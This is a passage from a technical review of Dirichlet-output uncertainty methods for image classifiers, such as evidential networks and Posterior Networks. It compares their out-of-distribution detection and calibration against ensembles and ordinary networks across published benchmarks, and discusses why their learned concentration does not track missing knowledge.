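| MNIST against KMNIST | 94.6 | 98.3 | 99.9 |
| MNIST against FashionMNIST | 97.2 | 98.9 | 99.9 |
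| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 77.7 | 83.0 | 85.5 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 82.1 | 84.8 | 88.2 |

The density accounts for only part of these gains. Yoon and Kim also used spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer of the encoder can stretch distances. The density step multiplies all raw scores by the same positive s, which leaves the predicted class unchanged, so variants that differ only in this step should have the same accuracy. Two pairs of variants in the CIFAR-10 ablation have matching accuracies. In the pair with 88.6 per cent, apparently without spectral normalisation, the density step raised the AUPR against SVHN from 80.5 to 85.0. In the pair with 91.1 per cent, apparently with it, the step raised the AUPR only from 84.6 to 85.5. The original evidential network scored 79.1, so most of the improvement was possible without the density step.

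For corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the advantage over a plain softmax network was small. With the highest class probability as the score, AUPR was 57.9 per cent against the softmax network's 56.4 at the mildest level of corruption, and 77.7 against 75.0 at the most severe.

### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

All three methods measure density in the encoder's feature space, so they can detect an unfamiliar input only if its features are unusual. The encoder learns features that help separate the training classes, and training does not require it to keep any other information. Charpentier and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies objects by shape. If its features contain no information about colour, it will probably not detect a change of colour.

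Shen and colleagues report a more serious case in an appendix on density models. They trained a Posterior Network with only two features and mapped h over the whole feature space. The density model worked as intended, giving low h near the training examples and high h elsewhere. But the encoder placed unfamiliar images in the same region as familiar ones, so they also got a low h. This failure, called feature collapse, happens before the density is computed, so a better flow would not prevent it.

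Spectral normalisation does not rule out feature collapse, in which an encoder gives different images similar features. It limits how far the encoder can stretch distances, which keeps similar images from getting very different features. Preventing collapse requires a limit on how much the encoder can shrink distances. Residual blocks, which add a block's input to its output, can provide this limit if the added part is small enough. Yoon and Kim therefore assume residual blocks when they prove that uncertainty grows with distance from the training inputs. The networks in their main experiments, a small convolutional network for MNIST and VGG16 for CIFAR-10, have no residual blocks, so the proof does not apply to them.

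### The number of features

More features would give the encoder more room to separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, but they make the density harder to use. At the centre of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in each of H dimensions, the density is (2π)^(−H/2). For a class with 5,000 training examples, this gives 796 units of evidence with two features, 20 with six and less than a billionth of a unit with 32. With 32 features, a familiar input would have almost the same α0 as an unfamiliar one, unless the encoder placed the training examples very close together. The constant C in Natural Posterior Networks grows with the number of features to offset this.

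In 2020 Charpentier and colleagues tested Posterior Networks with 2, 6, 10 and 32 features on four datasets. Performance generally held up at 6 and 10 features and dropped at 32. Shen and colleagues also conclude that density models may fail at moderate dimensions, but the experiment in their appendix is not direct evidence for this because it always used two features.

Their wider comparison gives reason to doubt that density helps on images. It includes Belief Matching, which outputs the Dirichlet parameters directly and uses a loss equivalent to that of Posterior Networks. The table gives AUROC in per cent for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

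| Model | Score | SVHN | FashionMNIST | TinyImageNet | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief Matching | Mutual information | 97.5 | 93.6 | 87.4 | 98.8 |
| Belief Matching | h | 97.0 | 93.3 | 87.7 | 98.3 |
| Posterior Network | Mutual information | 94.4 | 89.8 | 86.3 | 96.8 |
| Posterior Network | h | 95.5 | 90.6 | 86.8 | 97.8 |
| Natural Posterior Network | Mutual information | 17.8 | 21.0 | 26.3 | 14.9 |
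| Natural Posterior Network | h | 67.0 | 60.6 | 54.6 | 69.7 |

The Posterior Network did worse than the model without a density on all four tests, by either score. The result was reversed on artificial data with two input dimensions, where both density models could separate the training region from its surroundings and Belief Matching, which has no density, could not. A density evidently helps when the features preserve distances between inputs, which is easy in two dimensions and much harder for photographs.

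The mutual information of the Natural Posterior Network ranked most of the unfamiliar images as more familiar than images from the training classes. At a fixed mean, mutual information falls as evidence rises, so the flow probably assigned these images a higher density than CIFAR-10 images. Differential entropy did better, perhaps because the class probabilities for unfamiliar images were more even, which raises h. The 2021 paper reported no such reversal for SVHN, so details of training must matter. Shen and colleagues gave the Natural Posterior Network 16 features and the Posterior Network six, but they did not test whether this difference caused the failure.

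## Whether the learned concentration reflects missing knowledge

Knowledge uncertainty is by definition the part that more data would remove. One test, which needs no unfamiliar inputs, is therefore to train the same network on more and more data and check whether, for familiar inputs, its mutual information falls towards zero and its total concentration α0 rises. A Dirichlet posterior computed by counting observations passes this test. If one kind of input, always with the same label, makes up 1 per cent of the data in a ten-class problem, a thousand examples include 10 observations of it, which gives α0 = 20 under the flat prior. A million examples include 10,000, which gives α0 = 10,010.

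### One target for any number of examples

Reverse-trained Prior Networks, Belief Matching and Posterior Networks rest on different arguments, but Shen and colleagues proved that their losses on labelled data have the same optimum. Write d_y for the label as a vector, with 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The density of a Dirichlet with parameters β + ν·d_y is proportional to Dir(π | β) · π_y^ν, so

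KL[Dir(α) ‖ Dir(β + ν·d_y)] = KL[Dir(α) ‖ Dir(β)] + ν · E[−ln π_y] + constant

The left-hand side is the Prior Network loss for a labelled example. Dividing the right-hand side by ν gives the Belief Matching loss with a penalty weight of λ = 1/ν. Shen and colleagues call this loss variational. If β is flat, the KL divergence on the right equals −h plus a constant, and the loss becomes the Posterior Network loss.

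The labels of an input x occur in proportions η(x), the true class probabilities. As shown earlier for the reverse divergence, averaging over several targets has the same effect as using one target with averaged parameters. The best output is therefore

Dir(β + ν · η(x))

With K = 10, every β_k equal to 1 and ν = 100, the best total concentration is 10 + 100 = 110. For an input whose label is certain, the parameters are (101, 1, …, 1), the mutual information is 0.035 and h is −33.3. None of these values depends on the amount of data.

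The best total is also the same for every familiar input, however common or rare. If ν grew with the training set, the total would rise with more data, but a rare kind of input would still get as much evidence as a common one.

The optimal output does not depend on the number of examples under any loss that is an average over labelled examples, whether or not the loss uses KL divergence. A fully flexible network can fit its output at each x separately, so the optimal α at x minimises Σ η_k(x) · loss(α, k). This sum contains the label proportions and the settings of the loss but not the size of the training set. The same holds for both versions of the squared-error loss of Evidential Deep Learning. Shen and colleagues include this loss in their theorem, with a fixed target that has no simple formula, but they write its penalty as the divergence of the whole output from the flat Dirichlet.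 The original penalty leaves out the correct class, so a clear example has no finite optimum, as noted earlier.

The theorem describes an ideal network fitted to the whole population of labelled inputs. A real network trained on little data may be far from this optimum. The theorem also gives no value for inputs that never occur in training, because the loss has no term for them unless an auxiliary set adds one.

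### Experiments with more data and a smaller penalty

Shen and colleagues tested the prediction on networks of ordinary size, trained on finite data. They trained these models on samples of increasing size and measured the average mutual information on held-out images. Accuracy rose with sample size, but mutual information stayed almost constant and did not approach zero. They found the same pattern on two-dimensional artificial data.

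The estimate of data uncertainty has the opposite fault. It should be a fixed property of the labels, but in their experiments it changed with λ. The fixed target explains this change. An input whose label is certain has zero data uncertainty, but with ten classes, the expected entropy of the best output is 0.43 when λ is 0.01 and 0.009 when λ is 0.0001.

In another experiment, Shen and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with λ at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 and tested them against four unfamiliar datasets. Average AUROC generally improved as λ fell. Lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.0001 raises the target evidence for each familiar image from 10 units to 10,000. The training set had 40,000 images, 4,000 per class, so at the best setting the target for a single image represents more observations than its class had images. Choosing λ for good detection therefore moves the total concentration further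 from any plausible count of observations.

The larger numbers cannot explain the improvement by themselves, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The networks must have learned a different ordering when trained to output more evidence. This does not follow from the theorem, which covers only familiar inputs.

A network can output a high total concentration, α0, even when it has completely failed to learn. In *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026) trained an evidential network on CIFAR-100 without gradually phasing in the KL penalty. Accuracy fell to 1 per cent, the rate for guessing, while the average α0 grew to about ten million because the network had inflated the evidence for all classes equally. If α0 were read as a count of evidence, this output would mean that the network had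 overwhelming evidence that all 100 classes are equally likely for every image.

### The entropy of a point mass

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman raised the problem in 2022, in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Through Loss Minimisation*. According to Shen and colleagues, the paper sets two requirements for a distribution over class probabilities. Its expected uncertainty should fall steadily as the dataset grows, and with unlimited data the distribution should shrink to a point mass, which puts all the probability on a single set of class probabilities.

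The paper makes three claims about the Posterior Network loss, E[−ln π_y] − λ · h:

- With λ = 0, the best output is a point mass for any amount of data. Uncertainty is zero from the start, so it cannot fall.
- If λ is too large, the output never shrinks to a point mass.
- If λ is positive but too small, uncertainty again fails to fall steadily.

Shen and colleagues object that the proofs of the last two claims set the differential entropy of a point mass to 0. The ordinary entropy of a certain outcome is 0, but h tends to minus infinity as a Dirichlet contracts to a point. The flat three-class Dirichlet, which represents complete ignorance, has an h of −0.69, so a value of 0 for the point mass would make complete certainty look more uncertain than ignorance.

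With the correct value, the term −λ · h is infinite for a point mass, however small λ is, so no positive λ can make a point mass the best output. According to Shen and colleagues, this invalidates the claim about small λ but strengthens the one about large λ, which now holds for every positive λ. The error affects the proofs more than the criticism, because the network's output still reaches certainty too soon without the entropy term and never reaches it with the term.

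### What single labels can reveal

In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), the same three researchers asked whether a better loss could fix this. A proper scoring rule is a loss whose average is lowest when the prediction matches the true distribution. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule for ordinary class probabilities. They extended the definition to distributions over class probabilities and argued that practically no loss satisfies the extended version.

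A label carries no information about the spread of the Dirichlet. Suppose someone draws class probabilities from a Dirichlet, draws one label from them, and repeats this many times. Under both (1, 1, 1) and (100, 100, 100), each of the three classes makes up about a third of the labels. The two sets of labels have the same distribution, so no loss that uses only those labels can identify which Dirichlet produced them.

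Shen and colleagues reply that the argument has limited scope because the KL losses compare the output with a target distribution instead of a label. This reply is convincing when the target comes from another source, such as a set of other models, but less so for the standard losses. Their targets, β + ν·d_y, contain no information from the data except the label, and the spread comes entirely from β and ν.

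### A comparison with retrained classifiers

In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, including the three who wrote the earlier papers, proposed a way to measure how wrong the spread is. They repeatedly draw a new training set of the same size from the same source, train an ordinary classifier on it, and record its class probabilities for an input x. The distribution of these probabilities, which they call the reference distribution, shows how much the prediction depends on the particular training set. A Dirichlet network's output for x should resemble this distribution.

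The reference depends on the architecture and the optimiser, and the authors do not present it as the true amount of ignorance. It also leaves out errors that all the classifiers share, so if every retrained network makes the same mistake, the reference is narrow and in the wrong place. But it narrows as the training set grows, at least for well-behaved classifiers, so it is a reasonable target for the part of knowledge uncertainty that comes from limited data.

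Jürgens and colleagues proved that without a penalty, a loss averaged over the Dirichlet allows a point mass as an optimum. With a penalty that pulls the output towards a fixed prior, they showed that for any data source there is some λ and some input for which the output differs from the reference. In the proof, λ fixes the sum of the uncertainties over all training inputs, and a small λ makes that sum too small. This result is weak because some other λ might still work. The fixed target removes most of this weakness, because the reference narrows with more data while the best output stays the same, so one λ cannot be right for every size of training set.

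They also ran a simulation with two classes and one input x. The training inputs lay between 0 and 0.5, and the probability of the first class was 0.5 + 0.4 · sin(2πx), which ranges from 0.5 to 0.9. They estimated the reference from 100 training sets and compared it with Dirichlet networks trained on 100, 500 and 1,000 examples.

Without a penalty, the output was close to a point mass, and in longer runs its parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. With λ = 0.01, the output was wider but still differed substantially from the reference, especially for inputs above 0.5, where there was no training data. Varying λ from 0 to 0.5 did not bring the output noticeably closer to the reference. For λ = 0.01, the theorem predicts a total concentration of 102, so where the true probability is 0.7, the standard deviation should be about 0.045 for all three training set sizes,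 whereas the spread of a well-behaved estimate would shrink to about a third between 100 and 1,000 examples.

Networks trained with a loss that depends only on the Dirichlet's mean gave different spreads in different runs on the same data, as expected when the loss does not determine the total concentration.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Shen and colleagues conclude that these models are better understood as energy-based OOD detectors than as measures of uncertainty. One reason is the identity between α0 and the energy score, derived earlier. Another is that the training losses push α0 toward similar values. With energy limits of −log ν and −log K, the penalty that Liu and colleagues used in retraining pushes α0 to at least ν on familiar inputs and at most K on OOD inputs. These values are close to the Prior Network targets of K + ν and K.

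If this view is right, the Dirichlet mathematics should matter little for detection. To test this, Shen and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with the squared difference between the logarithms of the output and target parameters. This simpler loss has a different optimum when classes overlap. For an input split evenly between two classes, with ν = 100, the optimal parameter for each class is about 10, compared with 51 under the KL loss. Yet the models detected unfamiliar images about as well as before, so the theory behind the original loss seems to contribute little to these results.

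Only Prior Networks fully match energy-based training, because they use an auxiliary set of unfamiliar inputs to push α0 down. The losses of Belief Matching and Posterior Networks push α0 up on familiar inputs, but nothing in them pushes it down on unfamiliar ones. The term "energy-based detector" correctly describes the number these two models produce, but whether that number is low for an unfamiliar photograph still depends on how the network generalises or, in a Posterior Network, on the density of its features.

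### Ranking without a meaningful scale

Scores that fail the test can still be useful. Jürgens and colleagues point out that detecting unfamiliar inputs, resisting altered inputs and choosing examples to label require only relative uncertainty, that is, knowing which inputs are more uncertain than others. For these tasks, the total can stay at 110 for all familiar inputs, provided that unfamiliar inputs get a lower total.

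This defence works best for comparing familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones. It is weaker for choosing which familiar inputs to label, because the optimal total concentration is the same for all of them and mutual information hardly varies. With ν = 100 and ten classes, mutual information is 0.035 for an input whose label is certain and 0.040 for one whose label probability is split evenly among all classes. Any useful ranking among familiar inputs must therefore come from the network's failure to reach the optimum. Such failures may well be informative, since a network probably fits rare inputs less closely than common ones, but the loss does not guarantee it.

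Jürgens and colleagues suggest that the scores may act as estimates of density in the feature space, but say this needs more research. The scores cannot estimate density at the optimum, because a familiar input has the same total concentration there whether it is common or rare.

The scale matters when comparing α0 across networks or over time. A hospital that doubles its training data cannot use the average α0 to judge whether its classifier has learned more or whether to collect more data. It could instead use a learning curve, which shows how accuracy on held-out data changes with the size of the training set.

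### Learning the spread from other models

Shen and colleagues attribute the failure to using a single set of trained weights. Many different networks can fit the same dataset, and the differences among their predictions give the spread a meaning that does not depend on ν. A Dirichlet network can learn that spread by distillation, which trains it to reproduce the outputs of those networks.

First, M ordinary classifiers, the teachers, each give their class probabilities for every training input. Write π^(j)(x) for the probabilities from teacher j. The Dirichlet network is then trained to give high density to all of them, by minimising

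−Σ_x Σ_j ln Dir(π^(j)(x) | α(x))

The loss is lowest with a tight Dirichlet when the teachers agree and with a wide one when they disagree. The formula contains neither a prior target nor ν.

Shen and colleagues compared three kinds of teacher, each supplying 100 predictions per input. Ensemble distillation, which Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales proposed in 2020, uses networks with different random starts. A method by Fathullah and Gales (2022) uses one network with dropout. Shen and colleagues added bootstrap distillation, in which each network trains on a different random 80 per cent of the data.

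In the experiment, bootstrap distillation passed the test from the beginning of this section, since its mutual information fell steadily to zero as the training set grew. The scale is still not exact, because the subsets overlap heavily and the teachers' predictions therefore vary less than those of networks trained on independent datasets. For a simple average, subsets containing 80 per cent of the data give a quarter of the variance that independent full-size samples would, which would make α0 about four times too high. The teachers' random starts add some variance back.

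The next table gives the AUROC of mutual information, in per cent, for networks trained on CIFAR-10. It includes Belief Matching, which fails the test.

| Method | SVHN | FashionMNIST | TinyImageNet | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief Matching | 97.5 | 93.6 | 87.4 | 98.8 | 94.3 |
| Ensemble distillation | 95.8 | 92.7 | 89.0 | 95.7 | 93.3 |
| Dropout distillation | 89.1 | 87.9 | 83.9 | 90.3 | 87.8 |
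| Bootstrap distillation | 97.2 | 94.4 | 89.6 | 98.2 | 94.9 |

Bootstrap distillation is only about half a point better on average than Belief Matching, whose mutual information does not change with the amount of data. So a good AUROC on this benchmark is hardly evidence that a score measures missing knowledge.

Shen and colleagues report a larger advantage on CIFAR-100, but there the distilled networks were also better classifiers. The bootstrap version classified 65.4 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 54.3 per cent for Belief Matching. When the highest class probability was used to detect each network's errors, the AUROC was 85.7 per cent for the bootstrap version and 82.6 per cent for Belief Matching. The Fisher-weighted evidential network reached 86.1 per cent without teachers, although its accuracy was only 55.9 per cent.

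Distillation has its own weakness in detecting unfamiliar inputs. The loss is a sum over training inputs, so the Dirichlet network learns how much its teachers disagree on those inputs and has to extrapolate to all others. Even if all 100 teachers disagree about a strange photograph, the network isn't trained on that disagreement. The teachers may also agree about such a photograph. Shen and colleagues state that they assume that, as the data grow, models agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones.

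The method also loses part of the original computational advantage. Each prediction still takes one forward pass, but training needs up to 100 teachers. Detection improved as the number of teachers rose from 5 to 100, particularly on CIFAR-100.

### Fitting a Dirichlet to an ensemble

Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki leave out the distilled network and calculate a Dirichlet directly from the ensemble's predictions for each input. They take the mean μ_k and variance σ_k² of the probability of class k over the ensemble and solve the Dirichlet variance formula for the total:

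α0 = μ_k(1 − μ_k)/σ_k² − 1

If three networks give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the mean is 0.8, the variance is 0.01 and α0 is 15. If they give 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, the mean is the same but α0 is 3. Here α0 measures how closely the networks agree and involves no evidential loss.

With more than two classes, each class gives its own estimate of α0, and the method averages them, which can hide disagreement. Suppose the mean probabilities are 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01, with standard deviations of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.01. The estimates of α0 are then about 5, 5 and 98, which average to 36. The fitted Dirichlet therefore has a standard deviation of 0.08 for the first class instead of 0.2. Refining the parameters by maximum likelihood did not consistently improve the results.

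They tested the method on DermaMNIST, a set of 10,015 skin images in seven classes, with an ensemble of 50 networks. Each classifier gave no answer when the summed variance of its Dirichlet exceeded a threshold. They chose the threshold on separate images so that about 10 per cent of the remaining answers would be wrong. The evidential networks in the table differ in their loss and in how they compute evidence. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and is averaged here over the classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

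| Model | Accuracy on all 1,002 test images (per cent) | Images answered | Accuracy on those (per cent) | F1 on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 with fitted Dirichlet | 79.7 | 701 | 89.9 | 0.63 |
| Evidential, squared error with exponential evidence | 75.2 | 559 | 91.4 | 0.52 |
| Evidential, expected cross-entropy with softplus evidence | 76.1 | 634 | 91.3 | 0.43 |

The ensemble classified more images at close to the intended error rate and had a much higher F1 score. But it combined 50 networks and was compared with only one, and it was more accurate even before it declined any images, so the result supports ensembles more than it supports the fitted Dirichlet. With two classes, the variance of that Dirichlet is just the variance of the ensemble's predictions. The experiment also included no unfamiliar images, so it does not show whether the fitted α0 would detect them.

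### Possibility instead of probability

Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026), in *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, argue that probability is the wrong tool for ignorance, because it forces a complete allocation of belief even when there is no information. They use possibility theory, which gives every option a value between 0 and 1 and requires only that the highest value be 1. Under complete ignorance, every option has possibility 1. Their version of the Dirichlet is

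Pos(π | α) = α0^α0 · (π_1/α_1)^α_1 · … · (π_K/α_K)^α_K

The possibility function has its maximum at the usual Dirichlet mean, and α0 = 0 represents complete ignorance. For two classes, the prediction (0.9, 0.1) has a possibility of 0.36 with parameters (1, 1) and 0.00004 with parameters (10, 10). Changing coordinates does not alter these values, because possibility is not a density. This avoids one of the problems with h described earlier.

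The framework also defines what the spread should be. Network weights are more plausible when their training loss is lower, and a prediction for x is as plausible as the most plausible weights that produce it. This definition could pass the test. If the training data include many inputs like x, weights that give x a different prediction will usually fit those inputs badly, so more data should rule out more predictions. If x is unlike any training input, the weights could produce almost any prediction for it with little increase in training loss.

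Training needs a simplification, and Ni and colleagues assume a network with very high capacity. If the network can fit all its other examples whatever it predicts for x, only the label of x restricts that prediction. The plausibility of π is then just π_y, the effect of one observation. The code they print for the loss fits this reading. Apart from a penalty on the parameters of wrong classes, its gradient is that of

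f(α0) − f(α_y), where f(x) = x · ln x − (x − 1) · ln(x − 1)

For large parameters, f(x) is close to ln x + 1, so the loss is close to ln α0 − ln α_y, which is ordinary cross-entropy. The loss is again an average over labelled examples and does not include the size of the training set. In a fully flexible network, the best α0 would therefore depend on the label proportions and the penalty weight, as with the older losses, and not on the amount of data, although the definition behind the method does depend on the amount of data.

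Ni and colleagues report that the method matches or beats other networks of this kind on tasks including standard classification, data with many rare classes, distribution shift and language models. Such results can show that the score ranks inputs well, but not that it reflects missing knowledge. Belief Matching also ranks inputs well on CIFAR-10, using a mutual information that more data does not reduce.

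## Measured performance on unfamiliar data

To detect unfamiliar inputs, a score only needs to be higher for them than for familiar ones. Vacuity's usefulness for this depends on how well it performs relative to the alternatives, so the most informative tests compare many methods under one protocol. Hofman and colleagues ran such a test in 2026, with more than 20 methods and two classification tasks.

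For CIFAR-10 they trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, from scratch. For ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 for 20 epochs. The evidential network used exponential evidence and the original squared-error loss with its penalty. They scored this network and the Posterior Network by vacuity and averaged the results over three training runs.

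The tests also separated close unfamiliar images from distant ones. For CIFAR-10, the close images came from CIFAR-100, and the distant ones were MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers, textures and photographs of places. For ImageNet, the close images showed objects outside its 1,000 classes and came from two sets: SSB-hard, whose classes are the most easily confused with ImageNet's, and NINCO, whose curators checked each of its 5,879 images by eye. The distant images were textures and iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

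| Method | CIFAR-10, close | CIFAR-10, distant | ImageNet, close | ImageNet, distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 87.2 | 91.2 | 77.7 | 77.9 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 90.1 | 92.8 | 78.3 | 82.0 |
| Credal wrapper | 91.8 | 95.2 | 80.0 | 82.8 |
| Feature density | 89.9 | 93.5 | 68.1 | 79.8 |
| Evidential network | 86.1 | 89.0 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| Posterior Network | 83.7 | 88.7 | 54.7 | 56.4 |

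The credal wrapper finds the lowest and highest probabilities that any ensemble member gives each class. Its score is the gap between the lowest and highest entropy that these bounds allow. The feature-density method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, fits a normal distribution to each class's features and flags inputs whose features have low density under those distributions.

The evidential network did worse than the ordinary one in every column. On distant images for CIFAR-10, the 2.2-point gap is no larger than the evidential network's standard deviation between runs, but the gaps of 4.2 and 3.6 points on ImageNet are far larger than the variation between runs.

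In this benchmark, an ordinary network detected unfamiliar data better than an evidential one. The usual reason for choosing a Dirichlet output is that it takes less compute than an ensemble. On ImageNet, a single model took about 3 hours to train and an ensemble about 25, but an ordinary network saves just as much training time as an evidential one.

Hofman and colleagues tested Natural Posterior Networks only on CIFAR-10, where the AUROC was 25.6 per cent on close images and 22.0 per cent on distant ones, well below the 50 per cent expected by chance. Shen and colleagues had found the same kind of reversal with mutual information, so it isn't peculiar to one team's training run. Hofman and colleagues do not explain it.

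### Distant and close images

New object classes are usually harder to detect than digits or textures because they share more features with the training images. In the table above, every method did better on images unlike the training images than on similar ones.

Some datasets do not follow the averages, so how different two datasets look to a person is only a rough guide to how well a network separates them. On ImageNet, the deep ensemble reached 84.9 per cent against NINCO, a close set, but only 81.5 per cent against iNaturalist, a distant one. Its 71.7 per cent against SSB-hard, another close set, pulled the close average down. On CIFAR-10, photographs of places counted as distant but were about as hard to detect as the new objects in CIFAR-100, at 89.7 and 90.1 per cent respectively.

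The distinction between distant and close unfamiliar images matters most for the feature-density method. On ImageNet it beat the ordinary network by 1.9 points on distant images but fell 9.6 points behind on close ones. Hofman and colleagues recommend it to users who lack the resources for an ensemble. This seems too generous for users who expect new classes that resemble the old ones. The method combines spectral normalisation with the residual blocks of a ResNet, which should prevent feature collapse, but this evidently isn't enough with a thousand classes and close unfamiliar images.

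### A trained total against an untrained one

As shown earlier, the energy score of an ordinary classifier is −log α0 if each Dirichlet parameter is the exponential of a raw score. Comparing the energy score with vacuity therefore shows what difference it makes to train α0 with the evidential loss, since cross-entropy does not constrain α0.

In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) made this comparison with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The evidential network used ReLU evidence, a logarithmic loss and the KL penalty. The unfamiliar images were SVHN house numbers, images from 50 CIFAR-100 classes chosen for having no counterpart in CIFAR-10, and random noise. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

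| Score | SVHN | New object classes | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network, vacuity | 84.3 | 79.5 | 93.7 |
| Ordinary network, highest class probability | 85.9 | 82.7 | 91.4 |
| Ordinary network, energy | 83.8 | 85.5 | 94.8 |
| Ordinary network, nearest neighbours | 85.0 | 84.9 | 99.1 |
| Ordinary network, Mahalanobis distance | 60.7 | 57.5 | 85.6 |
| Ensemble of five, summed variances | 87.7 | 87.8 | 89.3 |

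The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from an image's features to those of a nearby training image. Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the image's features to the closest class average, adjusted for how the features vary together.

The untrained total did 6 points better than vacuity on new object classes, about 1 point better on noise, and half a point worse on SVHN. Each single-network result comes from one training run. In the benchmark of Hofman and colleagues, the evidential network's results on distant images varied by about 2 points between runs, so only the gap on new classes looks larger than the variation between runs.

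The ranking also depends on the kind of image. Vacuity scored 4.4 points higher than the ensemble on noise but 8.3 points lower on new object classes. Someone who tested only on noise would choose the evidential network over the ensemble and get worse detection on new classes, which are harder to detect.

All the single-network baselines in this comparison may be too weak. The ordinary network classified only 87.1 per cent of test images correctly, while the same design with a dropout layer reached 93.0 per cent. Ray stopped training when the validation loss had not improved for ten epochs, which may have stopped some networks too early. The energy and distance scores come from the ordinary network, so better training would probably change them too.

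The same problem affects the comparison with Ray's own method, which combines normalised features from two layers, Mahalanobis distance and a small network trained to recognise unfamiliar images. It reached 93.7 per cent on SVHN and 90.8 on new object classes. The small network had trained on other SVHN images, but a variant trained only with noise still reached 92.2 and 89.1. The underlying classifier, which had an accuracy of 93.1 per cent, is a more likely source of unfairness than the training images.

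### Corrupted familiar images

Blurring a CIFAR-10 photograph or adding noise to it makes it unusual without changing its class. In the experiments by Shen and colleagues described earlier, most methods detected these images more easily than images of new objects.

Tests by Yoon and Kim showed that the result depends on how strong the corruption is, so a single figure for corrupted images means little without the level of corruption.

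It is also less clear that a detector should flag corrupted images. A slightly blurred cat still has a correct label, whereas a digit shown to an animal classifier has none. If a classifier gets 90 per cent of blurred images right, a detector that rejects all of them discards nine correct answers for every error it prevents. For corrupted images, it makes more sense to measure whether the score separates correct predictions from wrong ones. The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 detection tests of Hofman and colleagues include no corrupted images.

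### More classes and a larger network

Moving from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet hurt the Dirichlet networks more than most other methods. On images very different from the training data, the evidential network ranked 16th of 27 entries on CIFAR-10 and 19th of 24 on ImageNet. The Posterior Network was 2.5 points behind the ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and 21.5 points behind on ImageNet.

Hofman and colleagues changed more than the number of classes. They also switched from an 18-layer to a 50-layer network, fine-tuned instead of training from scratch, and used different unfamiliar images. They lowered the weight of the evidential network's KL penalty from 1 to 0.01 and gave the Posterior Network 16 features instead of six. The benchmark can't separate the effects of these changes, but the formulas suggest why many classes would be a problem for both networks.

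For the evidential network, a likely cause is the squared-error loss, whose weak gradient had already reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 in Pandey and Yu's experiments. At the flat Dirichlet, this gradient is ten times smaller with 1,000 classes than with 100. The pretrained weights probably prevented a similar drop in accuracy in the ImageNet network. Still, the benchmark tested the original method, whose loss is poorly suited to 1,000 classes, and a newer variant might do better.

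Pandey and colleagues add that many evidential variants are sensitive to changes in architecture and need careful tuning. A result for one network is therefore weak evidence about another.

The Posterior Network's difficulty comes from the density. The earlier calculation gave about 20 units of evidence at the centre of a class with six features. With 16 features and ImageNet's 1,280 or so training images per class, the same calculation gives 0.0005 units. The encoder can compensate by packing each class's features more tightly, but it has to do so for a thousand classes at once while keeping the classes apart.

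### How much the choice of score matters

The credal wrapper uses the same ten trained networks as the deep ensemble, so its lead in the CIFAR-10 test, 1.7 points on close images and 2.4 on distant ones, comes entirely from the score. Both leads are larger than the 1.1-point gap between the evidential and ordinary networks on close images, so changing the score can matter as much as changing the method.

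Hofman and colleagues also replaced mutual information with the summed variance of the class probabilities. This lowered the CIFAR-10 ensemble's AUROC by about 1 point on every unfamiliar dataset, consistent with the small differences that Sale and colleagues found in 2023. On ImageNet, the drop ranged from 1.2 points on SSB-hard to 6.2 on NINCO.

A probable reason is that, as noted earlier, variance changes little when networks disagree about improbable classes. Suppose two networks each spread their probability evenly over 100 classes, with no class in common. Their mutual information is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the maximum for two networks, but the summed variance is only 0.005. If each network instead puts all its probability on a different class, mutual information is still 0.69, but the summed variance is 0.5. With only ten classes, probability cannot be spread thinly enough to produce such a large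 difference.

No score can help if the networks in an ensemble hardly differ. Hofman and colleagues also tested an ensemble with ten separately trained output layers on one shared network body. On CIFAR-10, its mutual information gave an AUROC of about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, on images both close to and far from the training data.

This comparison of scores covered only methods that produce a set of sampled predictions. For the Dirichlet networks, the results above use vacuity, and h could rank inputs quite differently when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes and 1,000 units of evidence, α0 is 2,000 and vacuity is 0.5, whichever classes the evidence supports. But h is about −6,594 if all the evidence supports one class and about −6,021 if each class gets one unit, which is much closer to the flat Dirichlet's −5,905. It would take only 126 units for a single class to give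 the same h as 1,000 units spread evenly.

Ray also used vacuity alone, so neither benchmark compares α0 with h on the same network. Nandy and colleagues did make that comparison, and the two scores were almost equal after reverse training toward a flat Dirichlet, but far apart after forward training or with corner-heavy outputs. Their networks date from 2020, had at most 100 classes and used auxiliary images, so the agreement may not hold for evidential networks on ImageNet.

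### Accuracy as part of the price

In Ray's comparison, the evidential network had one advantage over the ordinary network's highest class probability: it was 2.4 points better at detecting noise. But its accuracy on familiar images was 82.0 per cent, compared with 87.1 per cent for the ordinary network. The energy score detected noise better still without retraining the classifier, so there was no reason to accept the lower accuracy.

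The evidential network's class probabilities were also less reliable. Its expected calibration error was 19.4 per cent, compared with 2.2 for the ordinary network and 2.1 for the ensemble.

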